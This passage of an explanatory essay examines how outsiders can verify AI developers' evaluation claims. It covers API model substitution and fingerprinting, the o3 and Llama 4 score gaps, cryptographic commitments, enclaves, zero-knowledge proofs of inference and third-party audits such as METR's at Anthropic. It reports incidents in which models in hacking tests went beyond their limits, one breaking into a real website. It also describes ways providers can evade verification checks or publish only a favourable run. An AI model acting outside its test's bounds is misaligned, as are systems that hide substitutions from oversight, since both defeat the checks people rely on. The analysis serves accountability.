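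The public model may also have changed since the developer tested it. Developers retrain their models, adjust filters and rewrite the hidden instructions that go with each conversation, often without changing the model's name. Sometimes the tested version was never public, as with the helpful-only version of Astra. An outsider who gets a different score from the public model can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or tested a different version.

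Suppose the specialist could query only the invented developer's product, and the product refused all 200 attempts. She would get 0%, which neither supports nor contradicts the developer's 35%. If it refused half of them, she might get 18%. That looks like a failed replication, but it is roughly what she should expect if the 35% were right.

For claims about behaviour, however, such as that a chatbot turns down requests for malware or seldom lies to customers, the product on sale is the right thing to test, with its safeguards on. If the developer has released the code and prompts for its test, an outsider can rerun it for little more than the price of the queries. She should use a fixed version of the model if the developer offers one, and otherwise record the date of the test.

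### Checking that it is the same model

A replication also fails if the specialist unknowingly queries the wrong model. Researchers in countries where OpenAI or Google don't sell access often go through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three in detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly when they bought access from Google, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers.

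Zhang and colleagues also used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model chosen prompts and compares its answers with those of known models. They tested 24 endpoints at the three audited services, each sold as access to a particular model. Eleven failed, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. In their safety tests, the resellers' models scored from somewhat less harmful than the official ones to nearly twice as harmful. A researcher who reran a behavioural test through one of these services could wrongly accuse a developer of hiding a problem, or wrongly clear the developer.

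A provider can serve the right model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest, or use a compressed copy that needs less memory. Cai and colleagues tested the obvious ways to detect this. They trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of its compressed copy, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name might reveal its family but not its size, and a provider can instruct it to give a false name.

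More sensitive methods compare the service with a trusted copy of the model its provider claims to offer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's answer to each prompt among the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the trusted copy would hardly ever have written. At each word or word fragment, it measures how surprising the service's choice is to the trusted copy, sₜ, and subtracts the surprise that the copy's own choices would cause on average, Hₜ. The score for a whole answer is

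z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. Honest providers also use different sampling settings, which can make every answer a little more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for the whole batch. It then counts the answers with z above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce.

The company tried this with 200 requests on services that sell access to two open models. The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any ordinary honest service. When a different model answered one request in ten, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an older release of the same model on its developer's own platform, it never caught the substitution. The company designed both the method and the trial, so an independent trial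 would be useful.

All of these comparisons need a trusted copy, and for a closed model like Astra the developer has the only one. An outsider can still find out whether a closed model has changed since she first queried it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by sending a service the single letter "x" every hour and asking for one word fragment, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. Those probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers look for a lasting shift in their averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

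Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services from OpenAI. Of the 37, 34 were in open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability. The original weights can't change, but a company that hosts them can alter its software or serve a compressed copy. Anyone who wants to replicate a test on an open-weight model should therefore download it rather than use a hosted copy. None of the four providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change, and the method can't tell new weights from new hardware. It also works only where the provider reveals output probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the services they could reach did so.

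A more basic limit of this kind of monitoring is that it can only detect changes made after it begins. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) formally defines the question as whether the model's parameters at a later date are the same as when monitoring began. If the developer tested one version and released another, an outsider checking a safety claim will miss the swap because it happened before her first query. A developer could help by publishing, alongside its test results, the tested version's output probabilities for a few fixed prompts. Outsiders could compare these with the public model's probabilities, but they would have to trust that the published values came from the tested model.

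A determined provider can also evade most of these checks. It can recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model, or it can stop revealing probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably detects a substitution that the provider is trying to hide.

### o3 and the missing 15 points

Epoch AI's rerun of a test on OpenAI's o3 shows how hard it can be to interpret a mismatch between a developer's result and an outsider's. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said it could score over 25% on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. No other model had scored more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch ran its own test and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test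 says “try 10”*.

Epoch's lower score isn't strong evidence that OpenAI made up its 25% result. The model OpenAI tested probably used more computing power than the one it released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, and the two testers may also have used different set-ups. Epoch tested the model that customers could buy, and couldn't repeat OpenAI's own test because it didn't have OpenAI's version of the model or its settings.

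Customers who had assumed that the 25% described the product had a fair complaint. In a danger test, the same gap would be worrying because an outsider who tested only the released o3 would have missed abilities that OpenAI had already seen in a stronger version. OpenAI's own staff, or a thief, could have used that version.

Readers had another reason to want an independent run. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the test. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced its score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch had kept some problems back so that it could test models independently. A much lower score on the problems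 OpenAI had not seen could have suggested that it broke its promise. But to make that comparison, an outsider would need scores on both sets from the same version of the model with the same settings, and the 25% and 10% scores differ in too many other ways.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

In the same month, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's launch claims, which included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an "experimental chat version" had earned that score, and the version people could download gave noticeably plainer answers.

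Outsiders got further with this case than with o3, because LMArena released raw results and reran the test. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, which showed that the experimental version tended to write longer, more heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). It then put the downloadable version through the same voting, where that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. The original score was genuine, but it measured the experimental version rather than the model Meta had released.

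heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the model's name on the website included "Experimental" and that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its policies. Giving the exact name of the tested version discloses the most important fact, but readers may miss it unless the developer also says that nobody else can use that version.

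### A training breakthrough with a weak baseline

Academic researchers can publish misleading scores too. In 2025, several widely shared papers reported large improvements in language models' mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its answers. One team reported large gains even when the rewards were random.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven of these papers and found that most had underestimated how good the models were before training. In the paper on random rewards, one small model scored 49% on a set of 500 problems before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested many such models under standard conditions, had reported 64.3% for the same untrained model, and two other papers had reported about 64%. The low baselines probably came from poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings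 and software that failed to recognise correct answers. In several of the seven papers, the trained model's published score was lower than the untrained model's score in a proper test.

Anyone could download the untrained model, so several teams had tested it and agreed on its score. Outsiders couldn't do the same with the trained models. In the discussion below *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a reader objected that a better test set-up might add the same 15 points to every model's score, before and after training, in which case the improvement would be real. The researchers agreed that they should ideally have retested everything under the same conditions, but as far as they knew, the original teams hadn't released the trained models.

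The reader concluded that the seven papers had given too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false. *Mirage or Method?*, a later paper presented at a major AI conference in 2026, says it was still unclear when such surprising results hold. To find out whether the original gains were real, an outsider would have to run the trained and untrained models on the same test and compare their scores on each problem.

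## Reasons to withhold evidence, and ways to prove a result without publishing it

In the invented case, the specialist could settle the question because the developer gave her the tasks, the transcripts and the version of the model it had tested. Real developers nearly always withhold some of this, often for good reasons. But each reason applies to only part of the evidence, and a developer could publish much of what an outsider needs because none of the reasons apply to it.

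### Details that would help an attacker

Material from tests for dangerous capabilities can help people cause harm. A set of questions about failed virology experiments comes with the right answers, and the transcript of a successful break-in shows how to repeat it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this risk as one reason evaluators keep their questions secret. They add that a developer may want to hide how its safeguards work, because people who know the details can get round them more easily.

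In biology and chemistry, this is a strong reason to withhold transcripts, full task texts and the prompts that worked best. It is weaker for hacking tasks built on flaws that are already public, like the 41 in ExploitBench. It rarely applies to the marks. If a task's name would reveal something sensitive, such as the make of a hospital's booking system, the developer can use a number instead.

### Questions that leak into training data

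Developers train language models on large parts of the public web, so a test question posted there may end up in the training data of later models. A model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Bucknall and colleagues point out that publishing the scoring method can also do harm, because developers may build their models to do well on that measure.

When a test measures dangerous abilities, a model that has memorized the answers will mostly appear more dangerous than it is. It would be worse if a developer trained its model to refuse the published questions or answer them badly, because the model's score would fall while it might still have the dangerous ability.

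Developers therefore have good reason to withhold the questions and any transcripts that quote them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of questions or the model's result on each, and it is temporary. A developer that writes 40 new tasks every year could release the old ones as soon as it stops using them, unless they are dangerous in themselves.

### Trade secrets

Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, which gives a developer reason not to give away the weights. Developers also guard their training data, the internal design of their models and their sampling procedures, some of which use more computing power to improve an answer.

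Developers have a weaker case for hiding parts of the method than for hiding the weights, and outsiders can't easily judge that case because only the developer knows what it is protecting. A developer may also have a less respectable motive. If the version of a model that does best in an outside test isn't the most profitable one, the developer might prefer to test one and sell the other without saying so. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would identify it without telling competitors anything about it. A developer with a valuable sampling procedure can say that it used an undisclosed procedure and report the score with and without it.

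### The danger of running the model at all

An outsider who wants to find out whether a model lacks a dangerous ability needs a version without safeguards, which can be dangerous to run. OpenAI (2026) described two sets of incidents that summer in which models went beyond the limits of outside hacking tests.

The UK's AISI had given models access to the internet and switched off the filters that block hacking requests. In its instructions, AISI named the simulated networks the models could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models acted outside the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. AISI's monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, the models weren't supposed to have internet access, but a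 mistake in the set-up connected them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site.

These evaluators specialise in hacking tests. If they can have such accidents, a developer has good reason not to offer an unrestricted version to any paying customer. OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing, without setting new rules. The review includes how OpenAI identifies risky tests, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions it expects.

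This hazard is a strong reason to limit one kind of model access, but it doesn't justify withholding results from runs that have already happened. OpenAI described the settings of both tests in its own account of the incidents.

### What none of these reasons covers

The invented developer could publish two sentences: "The model succeeded in 35% of attempts at 40 hacking tasks (95% confidence interval 23% to 47%). We made five attempts at each task, allowed 100,000 tokens per attempt, and removed the model's refusal training." Nobody could use them to break into a network, they reveal no test questions, and a competitor would learn hardly anything from them.

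Developers should withhold some evidence. If a developer discovers a single prompt that unlocks a dangerous ability, for example, it shouldn't publish that prompt. It can still say that it found such a prompt and used it in the test.

Readers can't assume the worst about a missing transcript when the developer has a good reason to withhold it. But there is hardly any good reason to withhold the number of tasks in a test, so a developer that leaves it out was probably careless or didn't want readers to know that the test was small.

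### Fixing a result before revealing it

A developer that has to withhold its scores for a while can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that it didn't change them. The commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

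For the 200 invented scores, the developer would take these steps:

1. Write the scores to a file in a fixed order, as 200 ones and zeros.
2. Add a long random number and keep it secret.
3. Run the hash function on the file and publish the fingerprint with the date. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a fingerprint of 64 characters.
4. When it is ready to reveal the scores, publish the file and the random number, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

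The random number prevents guessing. If the developer committed only to the number of successes, there would be just 201 possibilities, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second to find the match. A file of 200 ones and zeros has 2²⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too many to try. But adding a random number is easy, and it protects short secrets as well as long ones.

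The developer may also want to reveal some transcripts and keep others hidden. It can hash each one separately, hash the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until a single fingerprint remains, which it publishes. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree. With 200 transcripts, the developer needs only eight other fingerprints from the tree to prove that a given transcript belongs to it. An evaluator could then ask to read 20 transcripts chosen at random. If the developer had forged 20 of the 200, the chance of at least one forgery in the sample would be

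1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) = 89%

though the evaluator would still have to recognise it as a forgery.

A commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the fingerprint. The scores may have been false from the start, or may have come from a different model. The developer could commit to two files, one with an average of 35% and one with 55%, and later reveal whichever suited it. A public log of fingerprints would help if the developer had to account for every entry.

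Commitments are more useful when the developer makes them before the test. If it commits to the tasks, the threshold and the number of attempts, it can't move the threshold after seeing the score without someone noticing.

A developer could also commit to a secret test and use it on one model after another. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest this as a way to show improvement over time in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They warn that the scores mean nothing by themselves, because readers don't know what the test contains. The developer would also have to prove some facts about the questions or eventually reveal the questions themselves.

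### Questions the developer never sees

With a held-out test set, someone outside the company withholds the questions from the developer. This guards against accidental leaks and against the developer tuning its model to the test.

Suppose the specialist writes 40 new hacking tasks in the same style as the invented developer's. If the model does much worse on hers than on the old ones, it may have learned the old ones in training, or hers may be harder. The two sets share no tasks, so she can't pair the scores. If each average has a standard error of about 6 points, the gap has to be at least about 17 points for her to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. With 40 secret tasks, she could detect heavy leakage but would easily miss a moderate amount.

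If the model is closed, an outside tester has to send her questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Bucknall and colleagues say this concern is why o3's test on ARC-AGI used a "semi-private" set of questions rather than the fully held-out one. She could avoid the risk by running the model on her own computers, but then the developer would have to trust her with the weights.

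Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Here the evaluator needs the developer's weights, and the developer has to receive the evaluator's questions in order to run them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements rarely protect the evaluator's privacy.

### A sealed computer that signs the score

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read its memory. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program inside, using a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to run a test on a model while keeping both secret.

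The enclave loads a program that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that the key belongs to that program. The developer and the evaluator check the signature, then the developer sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single score and a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. The statement goes into a public log. Customers who later use a model in another enclave can check that its hash matches that of the tested model. With Llama 4, such a check would have shown that the downloadable version wasn't the one LMArena had ranked.

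The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor. The prototype was also much slower, at 1.84 tokens per second compared with 202, and more expensive, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12.

The invented test uses up to 20 million tokens. At the prototype's rates, it would cost only $1,160 but take about four months on one machine. The ordinary processor would finish in a little over a day for $24. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with their own enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The prototype also ran only simple tests, such as answering questions and summarising articles. A hacking test would need its target machines and the model's tools inside the enclave as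 well, or the signature wouldn't cover them.

Readers have to trust the company that supplies the hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon. The parties could run the same audit on several companies' hardware and let readers choose which signature to believe, but then a single faulty enclave could leak the model or the questions. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

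If the hardware is sound, the signature proves that this model got this score on this test. The invented test could have received a valid signature despite its five impossible tasks and tight token limit, and readers would be less likely to notice either fault because the questions are secret.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip-maker. They show that someone carried out a stated calculation correctly, without revealing some of the inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and gets a proof that the answer was 5. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

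With a language model, the hidden inputs are the weights, and the calculation is everything the model does to turn a prompt into the next token. In South and colleagues' method, the developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the test as usual, and makes a proof for each answer that a model with those weights produced it. The developer can publish the whole bundle, giving outsiders raw results to re-analyse. It can also wrap the bundle in a further proof that reveals only the average, which readers can then check without seeing the raw results.

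Proof systems usually calculate with whole numbers that wrap round at some prime, much as hours wrap round at 12. If a sum inside the model could pass that prime, a cheating developer could alter the calculation and still produce a valid proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with a prime of about 2³¹. Some sums in a language model can reach 2³⁰, so Solberg has to prove for every step that the numbers stay below the prime.

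These proofs used to be impractically slow. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a toy model, and at that rate the invented test's 20 million tokens would take more than 1,700 years on one machine. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. Solberg's system appeared the same month. The table compares what the makers of each system report.

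| System | Largest language model tested | Time to prove | Time to check | Longest text | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | 2.69 seconds per token | One proof per token | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor | 17 to 21 seconds per request | 1,024 tokens | Yes |
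| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | No |

FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software uses to process the same text. That may be acceptable for a safety test, which a developer runs only occasionally. At 110 tokens per second, one processor could process 20 million tokens in about two days. The length limit is a bigger obstacle, because each invented attempt can run to 100,000 tokens and FlashProve handles only 1,024. Longer texts also take more processor time per token to prove. Sable handles longer texts, but its proofs gradually reveal information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model, so he recommends Sable for open models.

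Both systems prove the output of a modified model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas ordinary models use decimals and round them. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) also notes that FlashProve covers only replies in which the model picks its words without randomness. But when researchers scored 192 ordinary replies, none matched the modified model's top choice at every token (a word or word fragment), according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of a reply, though an optional setting checks them all by a looser standard.

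In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that an honest company might therefore be unable to prove an ordinary reply. This is a serious problem for a service that wants to prove what it sends to customers. It matters less for a safety test, because the developer can run the whole test on the modified model and prove those answers. Readers then need evidence that the modified model is about as capable as the one being sold. Solberg provides some for two Qwen3 models, whose modified versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

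Song instead leaves the model unchanged and has the proof check randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. At the default setting, though, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar trade-off. It commits to the calculation in a Merkle tree and opens a few random entries, which takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

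The software that makes or checks a proof may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used a formal system to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) reports that nobody is maintaining the published code.

Even a flawless proof about the weights may not cover the software around the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable described a filter that would detect when someone was using the model to develop leading AI systems. The model's performance would then silently get worse. Two people using the same weights could therefore see different levels of ability, depending on whether the filter had flagged their use.

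### Valid proofs of a misleading result

South and colleagues concede that a proof of a test result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In the Bayesian calculation, cryptography and trusted hardware can lower d, the chance of concealment, but not m, the chance of a miss.

Such proofs also leave room for concealment, because a developer can prove one run and discard the rest. Suppose the invented model's true average on the 40 tasks is 52%, just over the 50% threshold, and its scores vary between runs with a standard error of 2 points. A single run has a 16% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer makes ten runs, there is an 82% chance that at least one scores below 50%, and the developer can publish a valid proof of that run alone.

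Sable prevents one version of this trick. The model's random choices depend on a number supplied by the questioner, so the company can't secretly retry until it gets an answer it likes. But a developer that runs its own test is also the questioner, so it can start again with a new number or a slightly different prompt.

A developer will find it much harder to discard runs when somebody else holds the test. If the developer can run it only when an evaluator sends encrypted questions into the enclave, the evaluator knows how many runs there were and can publish that number with the score. Other people can't see the questions, so they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement that the test is good and on her independence from the developer.

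## Evaluators who see confidential evidence on the public's behalf

Suppose the invented developer keeps its transcripts private because they show how to break into a network, but lets an appointed evaluator read them. She spends a week in its office and then signs an attestation, a statement in which a third party confirms that it has seen withheld evidence and reports what it found. Hers reads, in full, "We have reviewed the evidence and agree that the model is below the threshold."

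Readers now have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer about what the transcripts show. Since they can't check the claim themselves, they have to assess the evaluator, and her sentence contains little that would help them do so. If she only counted the marks, she confirmed the 35% but missed the five impossible tasks and the 40 attempts that ran out of tokens. If she found both faults, she may have had a good reason to agree anyway, or she may have objected in a paragraph that the developer removed.

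### What an endorsement is worth

In the earlier calculation, developers called 824 of 1,000 models safe and 88 of those were dangerous, so a reader who saw only the verdict put the chance of danger at 10.7%. If an evaluator saw the evidence for all 824, objected to three in four of the dangerous models and one in twenty of the harmless ones, and published whatever she found, she would endorse 22 dangerous models and about 699 harmless ones. A model she endorsed would have about a 3% chance of being dangerous. Perfect honesty by the developers would have lowered the chance only to 7.7%. The evaluator lowers it further because she can catch weak tests as well as false reports.

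An evaluator's endorsement is weaker evidence if the developer controls who gets to speak. Suppose the developer approaches up to three evaluators in turn, stops at the first who endorses the model, and has contracts that keep the others quiet. If they judge independently, a dangerous model gets an endorsement 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³) and a harmless one almost always. The chance that an endorsed model is dangerous is then 6.5%. The evaluator who signed may be honest and competent, and her statement would read the same if she had been the only one asked. Readers would have to know how the developer chose her and whether anyone else had evaluated the model first.

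A right to block publication also affects what readers can infer when a review doesn't appear. They can suspect bad news if they knew the review was under way, as buyers do with Grossman's unlabelled box of apples, but they won't know that anything is missing if nobody announced it.

### What readers need to know about the evaluator

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of information that an audit report should give its readers. The list is based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The right-hand column of this table applies the list to the invented evaluator.

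| Information | What to report | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise and track record | Whether she has run hacking tests herself |
| What they evaluated | System, purpose, and what would make the result out of date | The release version without refusal training, until the developer retrains it |
| How they did it | Procedure, and how the evidence bears on the claim | Whether she counted marks or read transcripts |
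| Access and resources | What they could see, with how much time, money and computing power | 200 transcripts, one week, no chance to run the model |
| Integrity | Who selected them and who paid | The developer did both |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to get errors corrected | Whether a second specialist reread any transcripts |

Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations of their work. When the evidence is confidential, readers also need to know whether the developer could edit, delay or block the report, and what the developer removed. Staufer and colleagues recommend redaction as a simple way to protect sensitive details. Redaction shows readers where text is missing, which they couldn't see if the evaluator had agreed to leave it out.

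They then scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each item 2 for full reporting, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access and resources, and the other seven gave only a little. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background.

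Only three reports got any credit for integrity, and all three were developers' papers about their own models. The sample included seven reports by outside bodies: three by METR, three by the UK's AISI and one by Apollo. All seven scored zero on integrity, so their readers couldn't learn how the evaluators had been selected and paid. A government institute is funded by taxpayers and doesn't need the developer's money, but it may still depend on the developer's goodwill to see an unreleased model. Two of AISI's reports and Apollo's report scored about 1.2 overall, while METR's scored between 0.78 and 0.89.

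These scores measure only how much evaluators disclose in their reports. An evaluator could do excellent work and still score poorly because it described the work badly. Another could get full marks for review just by explaining why nobody had reviewed its work. The reports are also old, and METR has since become much more open about its access and its contracts.

### The case for auditors, and the case for repeatable tests

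Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't give the public well-founded trust in the most advanced AI companies. Many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, and most people couldn't interpret them anyway. Published information also seldom reveals whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. Other industries deal with this by letting independent experts see private records and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo, so they have a professional interest in this approach.

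Auditors differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit justifies. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels instead describe what a developer hands over.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; the findings mainly concern a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all leading AI systems |
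| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more private information and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough that the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

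Even by its supporters' account, no audit available today can rule out deception by a determined company. The developer could, for example, have shown the invented evaluator only the worst five of eight attempts at each task. She could have asked for the computer logs, but the developer would have supplied those too.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, as the invented developer did with its three evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when the facts it relied on change, because developers alter their models so often that an accurate audit can become misleading within weeks.

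A sceptic can reply that a result nobody else can repeat is only an expert's opinion, however many confidential files the expert has read. An evaluator who has seen everything can still misread it, and if nobody else may look, the mistake will probably stand. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about twice as high as it should have been, and only METR's own reviewers could have caught the error. People found mistakes in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public and anyone could run them.

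That objection is strong for the invented test, because anyone with the tested model can rerun the 40 hacking tasks. A developer that can safely allow this shouldn't offer an attestation instead. The objection is weaker for claims about events inside a company. Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic to find out how fast its researchers would have worked without Claude, so outsiders have to rely on either the company's own account or that of someone it let in.

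### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic claimed that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. To check the 26%, an outsider would need a list of the work, records of who did what, and the rules for deciding whether Claude had led the work or only helped.

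From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous abilities sooner than anyone expects. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how much code the company produced, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 important staff members, with some sensitive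 topics off limits. In a few cases Anthropic declined to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, AECI has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is wider because METR also has to allow for the index being a poor measure of progress.

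METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) hadn't caused the speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the share as about 80%, a number METR considers very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

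This doesn't confirm the 26%, because AECI measures how fast the models improve and Anthropic's other index measures who does the work. It does suggest some caution about the word "led", because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

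METR also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of a serious obstacle. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. This supports the sceptic's point about access. Even after 11 weeks inside the company, METR's staff disagreed about the pace of progress, and METR reports the figure of about two as the view of most of those who worked on the project.

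### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR reported that Anthropic had let it state its main conclusions freely but had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The published findings therefore leave out much of the strongest support for METR's conclusions.

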